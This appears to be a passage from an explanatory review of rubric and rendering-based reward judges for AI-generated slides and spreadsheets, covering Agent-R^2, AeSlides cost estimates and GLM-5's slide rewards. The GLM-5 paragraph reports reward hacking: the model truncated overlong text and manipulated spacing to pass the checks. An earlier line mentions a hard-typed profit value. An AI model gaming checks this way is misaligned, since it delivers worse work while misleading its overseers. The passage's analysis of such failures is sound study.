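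The closest example to the pricing workbooks is *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce documents, slides and spreadsheets. A larger model grades each file against a rubric. For a spreadsheet, the grader receives the recalculated values, the formulas and images of the pages. It could therefore detect both Q's attractive layout and the typed 2500 in its profit cell, whereas a voter might see only the layout. Because the grader receives all this evidence together, it can weigh function against appearance without a fixed formula, but it may weigh them badly.

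The judge in *Agent-R$^2$* doesn't open the file and try different inputs, because the researchers found this too inefficient during training. Looking at a rendered file is much cheaper. *AeSlides* (2026) estimates that judging 50,000 slides would cost about $200 with GPT-5.2, or $6 with the smallest GPT-5 model. Even the higher figure is less than half a cent per slide, whereas Kundurthy and colleagues paid $10 per answer for a judge that changes inputs and recalculates.

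*GLM-5* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own large Chinese model, describes in detail the rewards for slides. The model writes each slide as a web page. One set of rules checks the code for properties such as spacing, colour and repeated images. A second measures the rendered sizes and positions of elements, and a third checks for visual faults such as unusual areas of empty space.

During training, the model learned to satisfy the measurements without making better slides, for example by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. The developers changed the rendering software to close these loopholes. A person would probably notice missing text at once, so occasional human review can reveal a faulty reward even if people don't label the training data.

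After reinforcement learning, the developers used the same checks to filter the model's outputs and kept the best of several attempts for further training. When only a few slides in a presentation had faults, they excluded just those slides from training. The share of slides with the correct 16:9 proportions rose from 40% to 92%.

People judged the presentations only at the end, and preferred GLM-5's to those of the older GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons overall, 65% for appearance, 60% for content and 57.5% for layout. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the slide rewards helped. The developers also don't report separate results for each set of rules, so it's unclear whether the visual checks added anything to the simpler ones.

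GLM-5's developers also compared an automatic judge with human experts on web pages. The judge was an agent that clicked buttons, typed into forms and read the code to decide whether a page met each item on a checklist. It agreed with the experts on 94% of 130 items, and most disagreements were about subjective visual quality.
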